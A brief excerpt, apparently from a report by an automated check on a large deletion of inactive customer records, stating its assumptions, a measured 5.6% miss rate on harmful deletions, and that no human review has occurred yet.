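> **Assumptions:** the check assumes that customers with no order in three years no longer need their accounts, that the simulator's copy of the databases, made on 2 November, still matches the live ones, and that the results hold for this deletion, which is about 20 times larger than any used to validate the simulator.<br>
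> **Measured miss rate:** in October, this version passed 10 of 180 harmful deletions of order and billing records (5.6%, 95% interval 3% to 10%). Its miss rate for deletions of this size is unknown.<br>
> **Human review:** none yet.
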